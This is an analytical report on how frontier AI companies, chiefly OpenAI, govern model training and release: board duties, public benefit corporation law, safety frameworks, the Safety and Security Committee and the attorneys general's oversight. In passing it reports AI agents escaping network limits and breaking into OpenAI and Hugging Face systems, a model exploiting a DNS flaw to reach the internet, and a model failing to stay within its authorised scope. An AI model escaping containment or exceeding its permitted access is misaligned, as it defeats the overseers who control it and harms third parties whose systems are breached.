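# Internal governance at frontier AI companies and its openness to outside safety input

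## Who decides inside an AI company, and what outside influence can mean

Frontier developers, of which the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Their internal governance consists of the people and bodies that decide whether to keep training a model, let staff use it or release it to customers. Some of these bodies, such as the board of directors, exist in any company. Others are recent inventions, such as a staff group that reviews evidence of danger, or a trust that elects directors but has no financial stake. Evaluators, regulators, advocacy groups and ordinary employees affect a release only to the extent that they can influence or overrule one of these bodies.

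### The path of one decision

In a hypothetical but typical case, a company has trained a model and wants to sell access to it. Its test teams evaluate whether the model can break into a network, do AI research on its own or help a novice make a pathogen. A staff group reads the results, judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough and sends a recommendation to an executive, often the chief executive, who approves, rejects or postpones the release. The board, or one of its committees, can overrule the executive. Shareholders usually elect the board.

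Companies make the decision at different levels of seniority. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models, compares twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and finds a wide range. At Cohere, the chief executive has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee decides. The staff group's view may not be binding. OpenAI's leadership can override its group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, recommends ending that power.

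Directors also work part time and see mostly what executives bring them, so a board's right to overrule is of little use when nobody tells the board there is a dispute.

### Directors and the people they answer to

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. A director is a fiduciary, which a Lumen Learning textbook explains as a person who holds power for another's benefit. An uncle who manages his niece's inheritance has similar duties. He may not lend the money to his own shop (the duty of loyalty), and he has to read the bank statements (the duty of care). When directors meet both duties, Delaware's courts mostly leave their decisions alone, which lawyers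 call the business judgment rule. In *The Delaware Way*, the state presents this rule as the heart of its corporate law.

Ordinarily, only shareholders can hold directors to any of this. When Anthropic explained why it wanted something different, it listed the sources of shareholders' influence: they elect directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. People whom a model might harm have no vote and no right to sue the directors over how they weighed safety against profit.

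A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. The form changes what directors must consider much more than it changes whom they answer to. Delaware has offered it since 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, an alert from the law firm Weil, reports that nearly two dozen PBCs have gone public or plan to soon.

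The law says the board of a public benefit corporation "shall" balance competing interests, although Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel at the time, told TIME in 2024 that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Outsiders cannot enforce this duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balancing. In a private company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. Once a company lists on a national exchange, a shareholder needs only $2 million of shares to sue.

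The first Delaware ruling on what PBC directors owe in a sale of control came on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash and accepted a rescue from two existing lenders. The deal let them convert debt into shares at $2.25, compared with $15.50 in the 2021 funding round, which could raise their holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued. An ordinary board that sells control must run a process reasonably designed to get the best available price. The court held that this rule does not apply to PBC directors, who have other interests to weigh, and dismissed the case, as the law firm Cooley reported in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). The court relied on a statutory protection for any informed and disinterested balancing decision that is not plainly irrational, which would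 seem to cover a decision to delay an AI release too. The statute protects directors who give up money for the mission, but it gives nobody a way to make them do so.

Boards also delegate work to committees, which are groups of directors with a defined task and defined powers. A safety committee may be able to make decisions or only recommend them, depending on the powers the full board gave it in writing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can delay or halt a release. A board observer attends meetings and sees papers, so she may learn of a problem early, but she can't vote on the board's response.

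New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq rules normally require a listed company to have a majority of independent directors, according to the law firm Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026). A controlled company, in which one person, group or firm holds more than half the votes, is exempt. Perkins Coie, another law firm, adds that such a company can do without independent pay and nominating committees. A family that sells 40% of the votes in its company can therefore keep a board made up mostly of relatives.

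### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

None of these laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must halt a model. Developers set those levels themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous capability levels, the safeguards each level requires and who decides. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year.

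The documents became common after the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, from Amazon and Google to Zhipu.ai in China. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the document database AGORA reproduces, commits them to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to assign internal roles and responsibilities, and to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing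 the risks, so a company could meet that last commitment by reporting that none of them do.

Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging those two to publish a full framework.

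These frameworks are voluntary, and the company bound by one can also rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them numbered 3.0 or higher and dating from February 2026 onwards. Revision may be sensible when the science moves this fast. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. It therefore matters who approves changes to a framework, as well as who applies it.

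### Training, internal use and release

Approving a model involves at least three decisions: whether to continue training it, whether to use it internally, and whether to release it. The word "deployment" can mean either internal use or release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses it to mean releasing systems as models, applications or services. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" to mean making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, and proposed a separate oversight board for it.

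Using a model internally can be riskier than releasing it publicly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may also allow an internal system to change code or launch training runs. Internal use produces none of the user complaints, press coverage and independent analysis that follow a public release, so a regulator depends on what the company chooses to disclose or what the law requires it to report.

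From May to July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing on hacking tasks got around the limits on their network access. They broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and some belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts this from the findings of a UN scientific panel. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A committee with authority only over releases would have had no decision to vote on, because the incidents happened during internal training and testing.

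Companies' safety frameworks differ on whether they restrict development as well as deployment. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model at the "High" capability level must have robust safeguards before deployment, while a model at "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development.

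### Four powers and a test of independence

An outsider can hold four kinds of power over these decisions: to advise, to inspect, to appoint and to block.

Advice is a view that the recipient may ignore. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, the staff group that reviews risk evidence, can choose whether to ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes one part of the evidence.

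Inspection means seeing the evidence directly, such as unreleased models and logs, and talking to the people who ran the tests. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI committed to the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this. However, they observe that at most laboratories an outsider who disagrees can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

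The power to appoint directors works more slowly but has broader effects. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can choose directors who take catastrophic risk seriously, but Anthropic does not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

Outsiders rarely block a model. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The department had no formal role in Anthropic's own process and did not need one to issue the order.

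A single body can combine several powers. Bank supervisors, for example, can inspect a bank and escalate from questions to warnings to orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the milder steps work because the bank knows an order may follow. They cite Switzerland's financial regulator as a failure. It had strong powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Judging a body's influence therefore requires looking at how it has used its powers, as well as which powers it formally holds.

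A body's claim to independence can be checked by asking who appoints its members, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and who controls the information they see. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise the questions of dismissal and pay, asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from Enron and signed its books. An assessor whom a developer selects, pays and can drop at the end of a contract does poorly on these criteria, even if everyone on the team is honest.

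Dependence on the company for information is the easiest kind to overlook. A professor who takes no fee and cannot lose her job over a critical report still depends on what the company shows her, and so does a director. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed a partial remedy from ordinary corporate practice: a team inside the company that checks its risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. The team would still be on the company's payroll, so it would help the board far more than the public.

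### Why have independent bodies at all?

The main argument is that management is under commercial pressure. Israel, an insider, told TIME that a company benefits economically from having the best model on the market for longer, while its safety researchers grow more confident the longer they test. Executives who must raise billions have an obvious reason to favour launching. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks company policies, claims in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies seem to set aside their commitments whenever these conflict with shipping a model. The group is a critic interpreting cases it collected, but its claim is consistent with the retreat from pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute describes.

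OpenAI's board had the formal power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but in November 2023 it could not make its decision hold. The directors, who had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits, dismissed Sam Altman. He was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, resigned. They later concluded that self-regulation would be unenforceable without external oversight, and that governments had to take part.

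The first argument against independent bodies is that the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour an outside supervisor with authority to stop a release, but concede that it may depend on the company for information, access and expertise. This seems a serious objection to outsiders who would substitute their own technical judgement for the company's, but it has less force against a body that only checks whether the company finished the tests it had promised.

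An outside body can also slow decisions. Anthropic hypothesized that a young company often works best with streamlined governance and few stakeholders, and that checks become more critical as its effects on society grow. Delay is sometimes the body's purpose, but an outsider who loses nothing by waiting may ask for too much of it.

The objection about accountability is harder to answer. Shareholders can remove directors who decide badly. It is much less clear who removes a trustee or an outside supervisor, or how anyone would know they had done a poor job, since the evidence is mostly confidential. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish who holds each power and who can override it, and that the supervisor be required to give reasons for its decisions. They admit that the question of who oversees the overseers cannot be settled for good.

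## OpenAI: from the Safety Advisory Group to the Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. The company's staff test a new model, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads their reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether to release the model. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees these decisions and can delay a release.

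OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the rules for the staff side and, in a short paragraph, what directors may do afterwards. The latest published version appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025, although OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

### The evidence the Safety Advisory Group reads

The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly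 dangerous new threat.

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, as well as internal-only agents that substantially advance the capability frontier. Before release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The biology tests cover the development of a weapon from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory processes. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

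Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, an attack on the model by human experts or an evaluation by an outside organisation. The group isn't bound by the test scores and is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. This seems sensible given how crude many of the tests are, but it means outsiders can't tell from the scores alone what the group will conclude.

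For a model that reaches High, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes how the harm could occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose additional ones or a more limited release. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This instruction favours launching with adjustments over not launching, though any company would ask the same of its reviewers.

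The group also considers what competitors have released. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than simply matching competitors' safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

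### Who sits on the group, and who can ignore it

The SAG's members are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or his designee appoints them to renewable one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes final decisions within the group. OpenAI does not give the number of members or their names in the framework.

The SAG has almost no independence, since the person whose launches it reviews chooses its members every year. A company needs such an expert staff group, and outsiders could hardly do its work as well. But the group advises management and is not a check on it.

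The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sends its recommendations to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Management can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI explains that the group has no ability to "filibuster", which presumably means that it can't block a launch by failing to reach a view. A deadline would solve that problem, which any advisory body can have, but OpenAI's rule goes further and lets management skip the group altogether.

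The SAG has the final say on a few questions. It decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous model, and it approves the "threat models", which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. The coverage decision may matter more, because a model outside the framework gets no Capabilities Report and therefore no recommendation.

If Altman overruled the SAG, the public would probably learn of it only through a leak. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasoning for the decision, but not the SAG's recommendation. Employees could discover an override by asking for a summary of the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and they can report suspected violations of the framework. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end the override power. Publishing the recommendation alongside the decision would be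 a smaller step that would show how often management uses that power.

Outsiders take part in this stage of the process only when OpenAI invites them, and only to advise or inspect. The SAG may seek expert opinions, and OpenAI will arrange outside tests of capabilities if it thinks a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". In December 2025 the company also planned a Frontier Risk Council, on which experienced cyber defenders would advise its teams (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg).

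### The promised rewrite

Version 2 substantially revised the beta version, under which OpenAI's Preparedness team sent the SAG regular reports on the latest evidence. It introduced the two reports on each model and dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, which had played no part in decisions. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and added the clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

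In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's and the European Union's new rules. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

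After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was tightening controls on its research systems and rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. A new model, Astra, was also approaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

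Version 2 covers little about Critical models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had none and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Version 2 required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The announcement linked to the April 2025 version of the framework behind this rating, so OpenAI seems to have reached Critical before publishing the update it had expected to publish first. OpenAI can reply that the same announcement covers the safeguards it requires for critical capabilities, so the missing standard did exist by then. That may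 satisfy the halt rule. But the company wrote the standard for one model as that model approached release, which a framework is supposed to prevent.

The rewritten Preparedness Framework had not clearly appeared by the start of December. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page do not include one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by scoring its attempts at tasks. OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify this.

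OpenAI's practice has moved ahead of its published rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes three stages in a model's life: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The SAG may check decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. The SAG also decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree.

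This closes part of a gap in version 2, which focuses on releases and covers training mainly when a model is near Critical. But if "may" means that the SAG checks only some decisions to continue training, somebody else must choose which ones, and the account of the post doesn't identify that person.

### The committee's powers and members

The SSC began in May 2024 with three outside directors and six employees, including Altman. It could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety and security practices.

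The committee changed on 16 September 2024, when the company published the results of that review in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman and the other employees left. Four directors remained or joined:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
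- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

The committee also gained the authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

OpenAI and the SSC's chair, Kolter, have described this authority differently. In a summary for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) again wrote that the SSC could delay a release. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published two months later, lets the SSC review decisions and require reports and information from management, but gives the Board the power to reverse a decision. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said the SSC can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

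A committee that can only request a delay has less power than one that can order it. The difference may be small in practice, because a chief executive who refused could expect the full board to take up the request. But the board might not back the committee, and even a board that opposes the chief executive may not prevail, as in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

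Version 2 also predates OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, when the SSC became a committee of the Foundation's board, separate from the board of the new PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a key part of their agreements with the company. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing powers.

In 2024 OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve an integrated safety and security framework with clear criteria for launches. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, changes to that framework follow the same process as releases. The SAG recommends, management decides, and the SSC can review the decision. The integrated framework may have been meant as a separate document. If it was not, the directors lost a right of approval within seven months, and management can adopt the 2026 rewrite unless the board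 intervenes.

The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to O'Brien. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, the committee now has five members, but the announcement of his appointment names only him and Kolter.

### Paul Christiano's four roles

Christiano is one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, then evaluated frontier models for the US government.

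On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he was joining its board and the SSC. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. Kolter also sits on the Foundation's board and has full rights to observe meetings of the company's board. Both can therefore follow the company's discussions and act through the Foundation on what they hear.

Christiano is also keeping his government job as a senior technical advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office within the US Department of Commerce that evaluates frontier models. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself in that role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

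The recusal appears to bind him only at CAISI, leaving him free to vote on OpenAI's models at the SSC. There is good reason for it to cover evaluations of every company's models. An OpenAI director who helped test a rival's model would also have a conflict of interest, and the Commerce Department showed that it can act against a rival by ordering the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. However, the recusal prevents the government from using one of its most experienced evaluators for evaluations. The footnote also leaves open how he should handle confidential information he may already have about other companies' models.

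The appointment is probably the clearest case so far of OpenAI giving a vote to someone who takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. The OpenAI Foundation calls him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and he said on joining that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". The committee had one machine learning specialist before him and now has two, which should make it harder for staff to get a weak test past it. But the Foundation chose him, no outside group has a right to fill the seat when he leaves, and he is one of perhaps five members.

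### Launches, pauses and a shelved model

The committee's first documented review was of o1, a reasoning model from 2024. OpenAI reported that the SSC had examined the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch and the results of its safety tests. OpenAI reported this in the same announcement in which it said the SSC "will become" independent, and it had already released a preview of o1 by then. The old committee therefore seems to have done the review, perhaps with Altman still on it. The review shows that directors saw the evidence, but little about how the independent committee behaves. OpenAI reported no delay or change to the model as a result.

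When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, Kolter declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may be justified, since directors speak more freely in private and details of a dangerous capability can themselves be dangerous. But a count of delays would reveal little sensitive information, and without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has held back several models or approved everything.

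GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, was its hardest case so far. The company announced the rating in its own name, and its *Path to Astra* does not make clear which body cleared the release or what the SSC saw beforehand. Under the framework, the chief executive or his designee would have decided on the release after a recommendation from the SAG. Under the 2024 arrangement, management would have briefed the SSC. Both may well have happened. Christiano joined eight days after the rating, too late to influence it.

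OpenAI also paused training twice in 2026. On 18 August it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared the new framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). That run resumed on 28 August, before OpenAI had published a new framework.

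The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a faulty domain name system (DNS) setting to gain limited internet access. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company later presented the halt as a safety decision that had set it back against competitors, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

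Reports describe both pauses as decisions by OpenAI and do not attribute them to the SSC or the SAG. Management probably made them. A board committee could not have responded first in September, because an escape from a training environment calls for action within minutes. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The SSC could have reviewed the decision to resume, since eleven days is long enough to convene five directors, show them what went wrong and ask whether the repairs are good enough. If it did, OpenAI would have good reason to publicise the review.

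OpenAI's executives paused twice in two months, at some sacrifice, which is evidence against the view that executives under commercial pressure will never stop on their own. But both times a model had already escaped the environment meant to contain it, so the pauses are better evidence of how OpenAI reacts to an accident than of how it weighs a risk beforehand.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence on that point. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the release it had planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company's tests seem to have worked as the framework intends, before any customer had the model. The decision is again attributed to OpenAI as a whole. It could have been a SAG recommendation that Altman accepted, a request from the SSC or a choice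 by management alone, and these would have quite different implications for judging the committee.

OpenAI continued to release other models. Its *Safety* page lists an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. The site's list of latest models still includes GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the Astra system card. It is uncertain whether the SSC reviewed any of these releases. Its briefings cover "major" releases, which OpenAI did not define when it set up the arrangement, and a model that needs only an addendum might not qualify.

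### What the directors get to see

The most serious criticism of the SSC is that it learns about a model from the people who want to launch it. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI wrote that "company leadership" would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee's members have other work, and a summary can leave out a doubtful result even if everything in it is true.

According to OpenAI's documents, the Safety and Security Committee receives regular technical reports, including on models already in use, and meets representatives of the safety and security teams. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework allows it to require reports and information from management. Since the reorganisation, Kolter, the committee's chair, can attend the company's board meetings and see the information that board gets about safety decisions. A determined chair could do a lot with these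 powers, but they work best for a director who already suspects a problem, because he has to know which report to ask for.

The committee would benefit more from having its own staff. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire people and play a robust role. He added that the commitments might turn out to be only words on paper, and that nobody knew yet. A handful of analysts who answered to Kolter could read the raw test results and talk to the engineers, and would not owe their jobs to Altman. Schuett's proposal for an internal audit team that reports to the board was based on the same idea.

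Even if management is fully candid, it can tell the SSC only about problems it has noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 against both the Foundation and the company, alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem every major laboratory has found, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations. But if OpenAI's account of the timing is right, executives could not have warned the SSC during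 the attack, because they did not yet know the company had lost control.

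## OpenAI: nonprofit control, two attorneys general and outside advocates

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its authority from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. This arrangement took its present form on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI announced a recapitalisation that replaced investors' capped claims on its profits with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation also received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

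The Foundation controls the company through Class N common stock, a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint directors, so its control does not depend on the size of its stake. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did, but it appoints no directors.

The stake mainly affects the Foundation's wealth. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Some critics thought the Foundation got too little. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares, since the company could be worth trillions if advanced AI goes well.

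The two boards consist mostly of the same people because OpenAI wanted to avoid "fragmented governance". Before July 2026 the Foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sat on the PBC's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July, and Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's in September. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors make up the PBC's entire board. Three of the SSC's five members are among those nine, so as Foundation directors they may have to stop a release they supported as PBC directors.

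The overlap also weakens one of the few legal remedies against a PBC's board, a shareholder lawsuit over how it balances profit and public benefit. The Foundation holds well over the 2% of shares needed to sue and has more reason to do so than any other shareholder, but most of the people who would have to approve the lawsuit would be defendants in it.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board has used its full power over the business once, and it lost the dispute that followed. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members (Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed his ally Greg Brockman as chair, and Brockman quit the company. The directors had the legal authority to do this because the nonprofit controlled the for-profit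 subsidiary, a majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote on who served on that board.

Microsoft, the largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group and would take OpenAI's other employees as well. On 20 November employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. Sutskever signed it, though he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, so the board risked losing almost all of the company's staff.

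By 22 November the board had agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, who now chairs both boards, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

Staff and investors still have the leverage they used in 2023, even after the recapitalisation. Employees can still leave together, and those with shares now have no cap on what they might lose. But delaying one model would provoke them much less than dismissing a popular chief executive did, so the SSC may succeed where the 2023 board failed. The 2023 directors also explained very little in public, so staff had to guess at their reasons. A committee that could point to a failed safety test would probably get more sympathy.

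### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for misusing its assets, so American states rely on their attorneys general to do so. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the state's attorney general as representing a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A California statute makes that state's attorney general responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state charities that do business there.

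The two attorneys general had this authority because OpenAI's founders set up a charity in 2015, not because of any AI law. They could not have used it against a competitor that began as an ordinary company.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI's first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. California signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day.

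### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware statement contain nearly the same commitments. Under both, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors. The California memorandum adds that this lasts as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. It also lets the Foundation remove directors but doesn't call that power "sole", so other shareholders may be able to remove them too. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue other shares that vote on directors.

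On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which the law usually requires a PBC's directors to balance against other interests. The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and also applies to decisions by the SSC's members.

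The rule lets directors launch a risky model as long as revenue isn't one of their reasons. A director who wants to release one can argue that humanity will get the benefits sooner, or that a less careful competitor would otherwise launch first. Both arguments appeal to the mission, and nobody can check whether the director was also thinking about revenue. The rule would be most useful after the fact, if a court obtained emails in which directors discussed sales targets while deciding on a safeguard.

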